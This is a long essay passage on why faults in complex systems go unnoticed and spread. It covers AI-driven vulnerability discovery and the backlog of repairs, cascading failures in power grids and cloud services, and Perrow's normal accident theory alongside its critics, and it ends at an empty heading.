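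According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes on the lecture, Thompson confirmed that he had done this inside his organisation. A colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, an accidental side effect like the slow logins. A more systematic defence, described in a doctoral dissertation cited in an annotated edition of the lecture, is to rebuild the compiler using a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results. Thompson's argument therefore shows that reading a compiler's source is not enough to check it, but doesn't show that checking it is impossible.

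### Why tests and reviews miss these faults

Testers mostly check whether a layer does what its interface describes, using the inputs they can think of. FFmpeg, a library that many browsers and phones use to play video, had a flaw for 16 years. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. This can happen because a faulty line can still work for almost every input. If a fault appeared for only one value of a 32-bit number, five million random tests would have about a one in 860 chance of hitting it, though real testing tools use better methods than random selection to choose inputs.

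A fault can also lie in how two parts interact, where people who inspect each part separately would miss it. In 2026, Anthropic used its Claude model to examine 25 open-source projects with more than 17,000 settings between them. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes one setting that required users to prove their identity with a certificate. A second setting was supposed to delay this check, but when the two were combined, it switched the check off. The program accepted the combination without a warning for 21 years. If the settings were spread evenly across the projects, they would form nearly six million pairs within the same project, too many for a person to review.

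A layer creates a different problem when it corrects errors without reporting them. Suppose a computer keeps the same data on two disks, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other. If an alarm goes off at the first failure and someone replaces the disk within a day, the chance of losing both is about one in 1.8 million per year. If the computer keeps running on the good disk and nobody checks until the end of the year, the chance is one in 10,000, about 180 times higher. Two disks are much safer than one in either case, but most of the benefit disappears if nobody hears about the first failure, just as the directors in Spolsky's story never hear about the crashes. Engineers can avoid this by having the layer report each error it corrects, as long as someone reads the reports.

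### AI and the search for old flaws

These explanations are mostly about the limits of human attention, and AI systems have started to search where people didn't. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, according to Anthropic, and the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that the thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other things.

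Anthropic has an interest in these claims, and at first few outsiders could test them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Mythos, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The critical blog flyingpenguin says that a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which Anthropic presented as Mythos's discovery, had already been found and patched. But FreeBSD's notice credits an Anthropic researcher using Claude, so the dispute is about which model found the flaw.

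It is harder to say how many of the findings matter. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94 percent of those reviewed. The confirmed flaws include real bugs that maintainers may never fix, for example because the faulty code is rarely reachable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, reports a much worse result for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its developers decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's automated scanner did not describe vulnerabilities and that six described minor ones. They had yet to assess the other nine. No human had screened these reports first, which may explain part of the difference. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for a talk, curl's lead developer,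 Stenberg, calls AI "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding the security context that determines whether a bug endangers anyone.

VulnCheck could attribute only 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them. But CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That number comes from Anthropic's survey of some of the partners. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own software.

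There is good evidence that AI can find real flaws that people missed for decades, even in heavily reviewed software, but much weaker evidence about how many of those flaws are dangerous. The discoveries also support the claim that faults escape notice, since thousands had. AI may be especially useful in the gaps between people's responsibilities, because it can check combinations of settings that nobody has time to read about. But most of the searching that outsiders can see covers open-source code. AI wouldn't find Thompson's backdoor by reading clean source code, or discover what the 1894 switchboard's builders left out of their drawings.

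### Has repair kept pace?

In open-source software, repairs haven't kept up with the discovery of flaws. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an analysis by the security company Tuskira of Anthropic's first 1,596 reports, which covered about nine weeks. Anthropic was reporting about 25 verified flaws a day, and maintainers were visibly fixing about one and a half. About 6 percent of the reported flaws had a patch at the time. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent, but the number without a known patch had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Some of the later reports may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent many of them without an outside review, and the patch count may be too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

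VulnCheck gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with only 15 added since September. KIberblick compared the analysis with Anthropic's own numbers and concluded that some, but not all, of the criticism came from a misreading.

The main shortage is of people who can judge the reports. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, say in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that they received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receive as many as 70. Just over 400 reports in a year led to 43 published vulnerabilities. The rest still took experts' time, and showing that nobody can exploit a bug is often harder than showing that somebody can. Stenberg says each report takes hours or days to assess, but the fix is usually quick once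 he has confirmed the problem.

Some of this work is duplicated. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). By November he saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). By then, over 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published worldwide in 2026, more than double the total for 2025, and a series of outages suggested that hurried patches were breaking things.

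Duplicate reports also mean that attackers with similar tools could find the same flaws. Anthropic used to give developers 90 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, because it assumed that nobody else was likely to find the flaw in that time. It no longer assumes this, and the limit will be 30 days for flaws it reports from January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Tuskira estimated that a fix takes three to five months from the first private report to reach the companies that use the software. Unless fixes arrive faster, a serious flaw could be public for two to four months before a typical company installs the fix, although Anthropic plans to negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure.

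## How does one failure spread, and why can repair be slow?

Even a common software flaw does limited harm if it stops one machine at a time and someone can restart each one. The danger is greater when many systems depend on the same machine, or when its backup stops too.

### A thousand parts

Suppose a system stops whenever any one of its parts stops, as a chain gives way when one link breaks. If the parts fail independently, and F₁, F₂ and so on are their chances of failing in a given year, then

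P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* uses this formula to show that a system can fail far more often than its average part. If each part has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, a system of 100 parts has a 9.5 percent chance, and a system of 1,000 parts has a 63 percent chance.

Independent backups almost eliminate this problem. If every part has one, a part and its backup both fail in the same year only one time in a million, and the chance that the system of 1,000 parts fails drops to about 0.1 percent. But if one failure in ten strikes a part and its backup together, perhaps because someone plugged both into the same socket, the risk rises to about 9.6 percent. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a dependency or a flaw. Adding a second backup for every part lowers the risk only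 to 9.5 percent if the same events knock it out too.

A system of 100,000 parts with fully independent backups would also have a risk of about 9.5 percent. Letting a tenth of failures be shared therefore raises the risk as much as having a hundred times as many parts, so the number of parts is a poor guide to how fragile a system is.

Shared dependencies also make it harder to get help. Manheim points out that family farms used to have few inputs and could often borrow from their neighbours, whose troubles rarely came at the same time. Modern farms may need satellite navigation, specialised chips and remote servers. Suppose that each of 1,000 farms has a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing control of its irrigation. That averages one farm a year, whether or not the farms share a server. With separate computers, a farmer whose system fails has hundreds of neighbours who can help. But if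 all the farms depend on one server, they all lose control on the same day, about once in 1,000 years on average, and none has an unaffected neighbour to turn to.

People often don't know which dependencies they share. After the earthquake and tsunami in Japan in March 2011, Ford and Chrysler restricted orders for cars in certain colours because a glittery pigment called Xirallic came from a single Merck factory in Fukushima prefecture. A carmaker could buy paint from several companies and still depend on that factory, much as many developers depended on Log4j without choosing it.

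Parts that start out independent can also become dependent on each other. Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, gives the example of portfolio insurance, a strategy for limiting losses by selling as prices fall. It can protect one investor, but if many investors use it, their sales push prices down further and trigger more sales. The strategy may have contributed to the stock market crash of October 1987. Crutchfield thinks power grids have a similar weakness, because measures that contain a local failure can set off a larger one.

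### Two networks that need each other

Power stations rely on computers to control them, and the computers rely on the power stations for electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built a mathematical model of this kind of mutual dependence. It has two networks of equal size, one of power stations and one of computers, each with random links between its own members. Every power station also depends on one computer, which depends on it in return. A failure then spreads as follows:

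1. Some power stations fail at random, and so do their computers.
2. The loss of these stations breaks the power network into pieces. Only the largest piece keeps working, so every station outside it fails, along with its computer.
3. The computer network has different links, so it breaks into different pieces. Every computer outside the largest piece fails, along with its power station.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until nothing more fails or nothing is left.

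If the members of each network have four links on average and 38 percent of the power stations fail at the start, about 37 percent of each network is still working at the end, according to the model's equations. If 40 percent fail, neither network works at all. A power network that didn't need computers would have 55 percent working in the first case and 53 percent in the second. More generally, a single large network collapses when its surviving members average fewer than one link to other survivors, while two interdependent networks collapse when that average falls below about 2.46.

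Someone watching the collapse might think partway through that the worst was over. With 40 percent of the stations gone, the working share drops from 60 percent to 53, 43, 39 and 36 percent in the first four steps. It loses only one to three points at each of the next eight steps, then falls to 18 percent, 11 percent and, at the fifteenth step, zero.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, members with very many links, become a weakness when two networks depend on each other, although they usually help a single network survive random failures. In the model, a hub can depend on a poorly connected member of the other network, which is likely to drop out early. For a given average number of links, a network with more hubs also has more members with few links.

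The model leaves out a lot that matters in a real blackout. It assumes that any piece cut off from the largest one is dead, but part of a real grid can sometimes run on its own power stations, and many data centres have generators. Dependence between real networks is usually only partial, and *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) cites later work by Parshani, Buldyrev and others in which weaker coupling made the collapse gradual instead of abrupt. The model also omits repairs, and no electricity flows through its links, so a broken line never overloads its neighbours. Buldyrev and colleagues checked their equations against simulations of the same model, not against real blackouts. Their result is a good reason to take sudden collapse seriously where two networks strongly depend on each other, but the thresholds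 don't apply to any real grid.

### The blackout of August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history began in Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy didn't know that their alarms had stopped working. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm software stalled while processing an event shortly after 2:14 pm, and new data piled up behind it. The system had no alarm for this kind of failure. At 2:41 the server running the software failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, because the backup had inherited the fault from the first server.

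The computer staff restarted the main server by 3:08. Their diagnostics showed everything running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff didn't check with the operators that they worked.

Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines hit overgrown trees, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. None was carrying more than its rated load, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. People at neighbouring organisations phoned to ask about lines that seemed to be out of service or overloaded. The operators discounted some of these calls because they conflicted with their own outdated information. The computer staff first heard about the alarm problem at 3:42, almost an hour and a half after it started. They discussed a full restart with the operators, but decided against it because the grid was already in trouble and the operators would have had even less information until the restart finished.

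After that, the failure spread too quickly for anyone to stop it. Another major line failed just before 4:06, and by 4:12 the Northeast was splitting into separate electrical islands. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators said FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. The operators would have had to know how bad things were to make that choice. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

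It is debatable how much of this was due to complexity. NERC, the industry's reliability body, attributed the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, rather than to a tree or an alarm processor (*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, 2004). FirstEnergy could certainly have trimmed its trees. The system's complexity does more to explain why the operators didn't notice what was happening, and why trouble in Ohio could cut off power in New York.

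### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside the operating system and receives frequent updates about new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that had been present since February. One part of the software expected 21 values, but another part supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software never tried to read it. When an update on 19 July required a check of the 21st value, the software tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked each update before release was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so it passed the faulty one.

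The fault spread because so many machines received the same file, and none of them had to infect another. CrowdStrike hadn't released the file in stages, which it has since started to do. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1 percent of the total, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and weren't affected.

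The failure was obvious, and engineers found the cause quickly. On the same day, CrowdStrike wrote a patch for one of the internal tools that should have caught the mismatch. Recovery took much longer. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to over 97 percent of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July. Those percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines working again on those dates may have been lower.

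### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, and many of its services rely on a database called DynamoDB. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the database became unreachable in northern Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Three copies of a program kept the list of the database's network addresses up to date, each in a separate zone so that the system could survive the loss of one. The failure occurred when two working copies interfered with each other. One was unusually slow and replaced the current list with a much older one, relying on an outdated check that its list was the newer of the two. The other was clearing out old lists and deleted the one that had just gone into use. This left DynamoDB with no addresses in the region, and none of the three copies could install a new list.

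Engineers found the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but the disruption continued until 2:20 pm. The system that starts new virtual machines holds a lease on each physical server, and it needs DynamoDB to renew the leases. Many leases ran out during the outage, and when the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. They got the leases working again by 5:28 am by limiting new requests and restarting some of the machines.

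The network settings for new machines then fell hours behind. Automatic health checks tested machines whose settings hadn't arrived yet, marked them as faulty, and removed working capacity. As in Crutchfield's examples, a mechanism meant to contain small failures made a large one worse. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the part of the system that was removing the capacity.

AWS doesn't say how many people the outage affected. The trade site Converge Digest reports that it hit more than 75 AWS services at its height, and according to Heise's *AWS Outage*, the messaging app Signal was down for hours. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, some users of an AWS data-analysis service couldn't log in anywhere in the world, because the service checked their details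 in Virginia.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that nearly 60 million people live in the affected area and that the last of them got their electricity back after around 17 hours. The trade publication Digital Substation gives 12 hours for Portugal and 16 for Spain, and says the collapse itself took about 90 seconds. That left operators almost no time to notice the problem, let alone discuss it by phone as FirstEnergy's operators had.

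ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) calls the blackout the first of its kind caused by excessive voltage. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage is too high. If a generator was helping to hold the voltage down, losing it raises the voltage further, and more generators disconnect. In March 2026, a panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and uneven abilities to stabilise the grid. This fits Perrow's description of interactive complexity and tight coupling better than the Ohio blackout does, since no single fault seems to have been enough to cause it.

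The blackouts of 2025 exposed more weaknesses in how interconnected grids operate than those of recent years had, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026). Many blackouts, however, have simpler causes, such as storms.

A less serious disturbance in July 2026 may have had a worrying cause. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reports that a huge amount of power suddenly disconnected from the grid run by PJM, and that sensors picked up voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. There was no blackout, and the cause was unknown at the time. The disturbance was centred in northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and regulators were already studying how sudden drops in demand from data centres can destabilise a grid. If many data centres respond to a voltage problem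 by switching to their own generators at the same moment, they could cause a larger one. The grid and the data centres would then depend on each other, which is the kind of relationship that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled.

### Why repair stalls

Repair can be slow even after engineers find the fault. AWS found its initial fault in under an hour but still needed most of a day to recover. People can sometimes restart a system they don't fully understand, as long as they know a safe order in which to switch things on. In Spain and Portugal, engineers restored the power almost eleven months before the final report explained why it had failed.

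A common obstacle to repair is that the tools depend on the system that broke. AWS engineers had to restore some of their internal tools before recovery could continue. Customers couldn't open support requests for almost three hours. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but a system that looked up customers' accounts returned invalid results and locked them out. FirstEnergy's staff had a similar problem because they could fix their monitoring system only by temporarily losing more of it.

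Repair can be slow because people sometimes have to visit each machine. CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, so the faulty file crashed many computers again each time they restarted, often before they could download a corrected one. Someone then had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If each visit took fifteen minutes, a million computers would take 250,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 125 people. Companies could spread this work among their own staff, but a hospital with two technicians still had to wait for them to get to every computer.

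A more basic problem for a power grid is that most large power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate anything. Engineers therefore begin with the few stations that can start unaided, such as some hydroelectric plants, or bring in power from a neighbouring grid. Spain was lucky that the French grid was largely unaffected. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* mentions only brief disturbances in a small area of southwest France.

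These difficulties are worst when the dependencies form a loop. Repair crews may need phones to coordinate their work on the grid, while the phone network needs the grid to run. Neither can come back first unless someone has a battery, a generator or a radio. Engineers can plan for this by designing some parts to depend on as little as possible. AWS had designed the program that installed DynamoDB's addresses this way, so that it could help the system recover from any kind of failure. It didn't help in October 2025 because that program itself had failed. Manheim similarly argues that computer networks in general are robust because people designed them to be, but mainly against the faults that their designers expected.

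### How far does the good record extend?

People restored all four systems, most within hours or days. That is good evidence that a complex system can recover from a sudden and nearly total failure even before anyone has fully explained what went wrong.

But most of the equipment was undamaged, and because the world outside the affected area was working normally, the people doing the repairs could get power, spare parts and advice from elsewhere. CrowdStrike's update affected less than 1 percent of Windows devices, and AWS lost service mainly in one region. Even the Iberian blackout, which cut off electricity for a day, affected fewer than a tenth as many people as would have to die to reach the 800 million threshold for a global catastrophe.

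A failure across a whole continent might leave no neighbouring grid to supply the power needed for a restart. A failure lasting weeks could exhaust the fuel for the generators that keep phones and hospitals running. The four outages are weak evidence about such cases, because the conditions that allowed recovery might be missing. Physical damage would be worse still, because factories build large transformers to order, often over many months, and need electricity to do so.

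## Are serious accidents inevitable in complex systems?

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow argued that, however hard people try to prevent it, certain technologies will eventually have serious accidents that do their damage before anyone has worked out what is wrong. He began working on the theory while advising the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

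### Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water in a sealed circuit, and steam generators passed the heat to a second circuit that drove a turbine. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so it has to stay covered with water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* how the operators uncovered the fuel without realising it:

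1. At about 4 am on 28 March, the pumps that supplied the steam generators with water stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as they should.
2. Pressure rose in the sealed circuit, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open.
3. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed, so the operators didn't know that the circuit was losing water.
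4. The vessel around the fuel had no water gauge, because in normal operation it was always full. The operators looked instead at the pressurizer, a tank connected to the same circuit. Its level was high, so they assumed that the fuel was covered.
5. Emergency pumps were adding water. The operators wanted to keep the pressurizer from filling up completely, so they cut back the flow.
6. The pumps that circulated water past the fuel began to vibrate because the pressure was so low, and the operators turned them off. The water level fell and the fuel overheated.

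According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the circuit was at one stage losing a net total of over 750 gallons of water a minute. The pressurizer looked too full only because steam had formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed water up into it.

The panel light for the valve was a leaky abstraction. It showed whether the valve was receiving the power that opened it, which reliably indicates the valve's position only while the valve works.

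In *Accidents, Normal*, his own summary of the theory, Perrow counts four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived realised what was happening, but over half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The two million people living nearby received an average dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

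Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but didn't consider their error the fundamental cause. Perrow points out that the operators followed their training, and that the plant's designers hadn't imagined that steam could make the instruments so misleading.

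### Perrow's theory

Perrow starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail. Engineers add alarms and backups against the failures they foresee, but in an interactively complex system a few small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and defeat these safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before the operators can understand it. Perrow calls the result a system accident or a normal accident. By "normal" he means that the possibility of such accidents is built into the system, even if they are rare.

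He placed whole industries on a grid according to these two properties. He called interactions linear when parts affect one another in an expected sequence.

| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities |

A chemical plant is more complex than an assembly line partly because it saves energy by using waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one. A fault can therefore affect stages that seem unrelated to it, whereas a fault in the middle of an assembly line won't have strange effects near the end.

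Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But only the people close to the equipment can understand an odd combination of small faults, so complex interactions call for local discretion. Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide both at once. If such a system could kill hundreds of people in one accident, he thought society should redesign it, shrink it or give it up.

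Perrow's theory covers only a minority of accidents. He says the vast majority are component failures, which people could have prevented. He puts *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in this group, because designers, managers and workers all made large mistakes. He blames such accidents partly on pressure to produce more, and partly on the fact that the harm often falls on other people. For example, one large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving its premiums between currencies than from the premiums themselves. It hired more traders and cut its property inspection staff, and the public suffered more fires and explosions.

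### Backups that do harm

The usual response to a possible failure is to add a backup or a protective device. Perrow objected that each addition is another part that can fail or interact with the rest, and that it may encourage people to take more risks. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

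The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of its booster rockets, and the secondary ring was supposed to hold back the hot gas if the primary one failed. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, write that the primary ring's failure caused the secondary one to fail, so the rings weren't independent. The backup had also helped convince managers to launch, because they believed the shuttle would survive cold weather even if the primary ring failed. If there had been only one ring, they might have waited for a warmer day.

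Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow about the limits of backups, but they point out that engineers can make a system safer in other ways. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to affect each other, or give two connectors different shapes so that nobody can join the wrong wires. Some of these changes also make the system simpler. Perrow's argument that serious accidents are inevitable is much weaker if safety measures don't have to add complexity.

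### High reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organisations that did dangerous work but seldom had disasters. Their cases included two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management, and firefighting teams. They argued that the right habits can prevent system accidents.

In 1999, Weick and his co-authors listed five such habits. Members of these organisations treat small errors as signs of larger problems, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to daily operations. They also prepare to recover from errors, and in an emergency they let the people who know most decide. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

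This seems to solve Perrow's management problem, because the navy combines a strict chain of command with local discretion. But Leveson and colleagues think carrier landings are a special case. Aborting one is almost always safe because there is usually little other traffic. When a pilot breaks off a landing at a busy airport, the plane may come close to another taking off from a crossing runway, and the pilot doesn't have enough information to rule this out.

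The organisations in these studies also had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, and they understood it almost completely. In peacetime, a carrier can postpone flights until the weather improves, but most organisations have goals that compete with safety. Before the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station.

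It isn't clear which organisations count as highly reliable. Roberts suggested including those that avoided catastrophic failure on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have happened. Dulac and colleagues reply that a hazardous operation could arguably fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with a fatal accident every day would pass Roberts's test.

The researchers also picked organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell whether others with the same habits had disasters. Perrow complains that accident investigators make a similar mistake. They find two suspicious conditions at a plant that exploded and blame them, but nobody checks how many plants had the same conditions and didn't explode.

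### Sagan's nuclear near-misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan collected accidents and near-misses involving the US nuclear arsenal and compared them with both theories. According to Perrow, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate because training was ineffective, people often failed to learn lessons, and the interests of particular groups took priority over safety. But Leveson and colleagues note that readers could take the same cases as proof either that everyone was lucky or that the safeguards worked well.

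A system can go decades without a disaster and still carry a substantial risk of one. Leveson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 5 percent a year, the probability of going 60 years without one would be about 5 percent, so a risk that high is unlikely. If the chance were 1 percent a year, that probability would be about 55 percent. The record is therefore compatible with a 1 percent annual risk, which would add up to a 63 percent chance of at least one accidental detonation over a century.

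The details of each near-miss are more informative. An incident suggests a robust system if a designed safeguard stopped the accident with several others still in reserve, but it suggests luck if it ended well because someone happened to be in the right place. Sagan also found that lessons often went unlearned, which counts against the optimistic reading because the high reliability researchers consider learning from errors one of the main sources of safety.

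### Does the grid predict accidents?

Leveson and colleagues argue that if Perrow were right, industries in the complex and tightly coupled corner of his grid would have more accidents than others, and that they don't. Commercial aircraft are in that corner and have very few accidents, while mining, which Perrow placed fairly low on the grid, has always been dangerous. Their third example, the high accident rates of oil refineries and chemical plants, doesn't work. They count these plants as manufacturing, which Perrow put in the safest corner, but he put chemical plants in the most dangerous one.

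Perrow could also reply that his theory covers only system accidents. If a mine's roof falls in because its supports were weak, that is a component failure, which the grid was never meant to predict. But this defence makes the theory almost impossible to test with accident statistics, because system accidents are so rare and so hard to tell apart from other accidents.

Leveson and colleagues' objection about hazards is stronger. Risk depends on how bad an accident would be as well as how likely it is, and the grid covers only likelihood. They say people have to ask "likelihood of what?" before comparing two industries. Perrow attributed the safety of bakeries to their linear processes. Leveson and colleagues answer that a bakery full of complex interactions still wouldn't explode like a refinery, because it doesn't contain the same energy or poisons.

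Perrow also admitted in a footnote that his reasoning might be circular. He may have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents, which would explain why the accidents matched his grid. He recommended testing the grid on new cases with more rigorous definitions.

The grid also treats each industry as if it had a single design. Leveson and colleagues suggest that Perrow was misled by the US nuclear industry, which historically used one basic design. But Perrow knew that designs differ. He mentions that Canada's reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, though much less efficient, and that many systems were complex and tightly coupled at first, until people found ways to change them.

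### Air traffic control

Air traffic control is one of these systems. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, with strict rules for handing an aircraft from one controller to the next. They also keep aircraft far enough apart that they can usually correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled.

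This is a problem for the high reliability researchers, who had used air traffic control as evidence that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe. The controllers' habits may well be excellent, but the studies can't separate their effect from that of keeping aircraft miles apart. It is also a problem for Perrow's stronger claims, because it shows that people can sometimes move a dangerous technology out of the worst corner of his grid without abandoning it.

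On the other hand, it supports his view that loose coupling makes systems safer, as Dulac and colleagues acknowledge. But wide gaps between aircraft limit how many can fly, and Leveson and colleagues describe a system that had barely changed in 30 years and was heading for gridlock. Airlines and passengers who want more flights therefore have a reason to accept smaller gaps.

### Measuring complexity without counting accidents

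Researchers have to measure complexity separately from accidents to avoid Perrow's circularity. Frederick Wolf did this in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), which notes that there had been very few tests of the theory since 1984. According to Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), Wolf treated a refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and control points, and used these to estimate the largest number of states the plant could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

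This is better evidence than the grid provides, because refineries have broadly similar hazards. But a refinery with more units and pipes also has more places where something can leak. The result would support Perrow's explanation much more strongly if investigators had shown that the extra accidents came from unexpected combinations of failures.

A refinery's financial resources also seem to affect its safety. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link between their available resources and their accidental releases. He suggested that managers may create tight coupling through their budgets, even when the chemical process doesn't require it. For example, removing a spare storage tank to save money leaves operators less time to deal with a blockage. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental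 Reliability & Safety*, which also covers 70 US refineries over the same years, reports the link in an analysis that accounts for complexity and coupling. So complexity probably doesn't fully explain why some refineries are safer than others.

Sammarco ran an experiment with a much less dangerous system, a simulated lighting controller. He asked 32 people to carry out tasks on a simpler and a more complex version, and they found the more complex one harder to predict, observe and use. The experiment measured people's opinions of the system rather than how many accidents they had, but it supports the part of Perrow's theory about operators' understanding.

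### The aviation record

Airliners are probably the best evidence that a complex, tightly coupled technology can become very safe. Perrow himself wrote in 2001 that the accident rate had fallen and that commercial flying was safer than being at home. Leveson and colleagues called the rate "remarkably low" in 2009. Perrow still expected catastrophic crashes every month as air travel grew, though he thought most would be preventable. These claims are compatible, because if the number of flights doubles while the accident rate per flight halves, the number of accidents stays the same.

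Airlines and manufacturers achieved this record partly by learning slowly from experience, as *The Aviation Paradox* describes. They could learn this way because a crash kills hundreds of people at most, and the rest of the industry can study the wreckage. Nobody could learn this way from a technology whose first serious accident might kill a tenth of humanity. Its designers would need to make it safe with little experience of failure, or learn from smaller accidents and near-misses.

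### What does "inevitable" mean?

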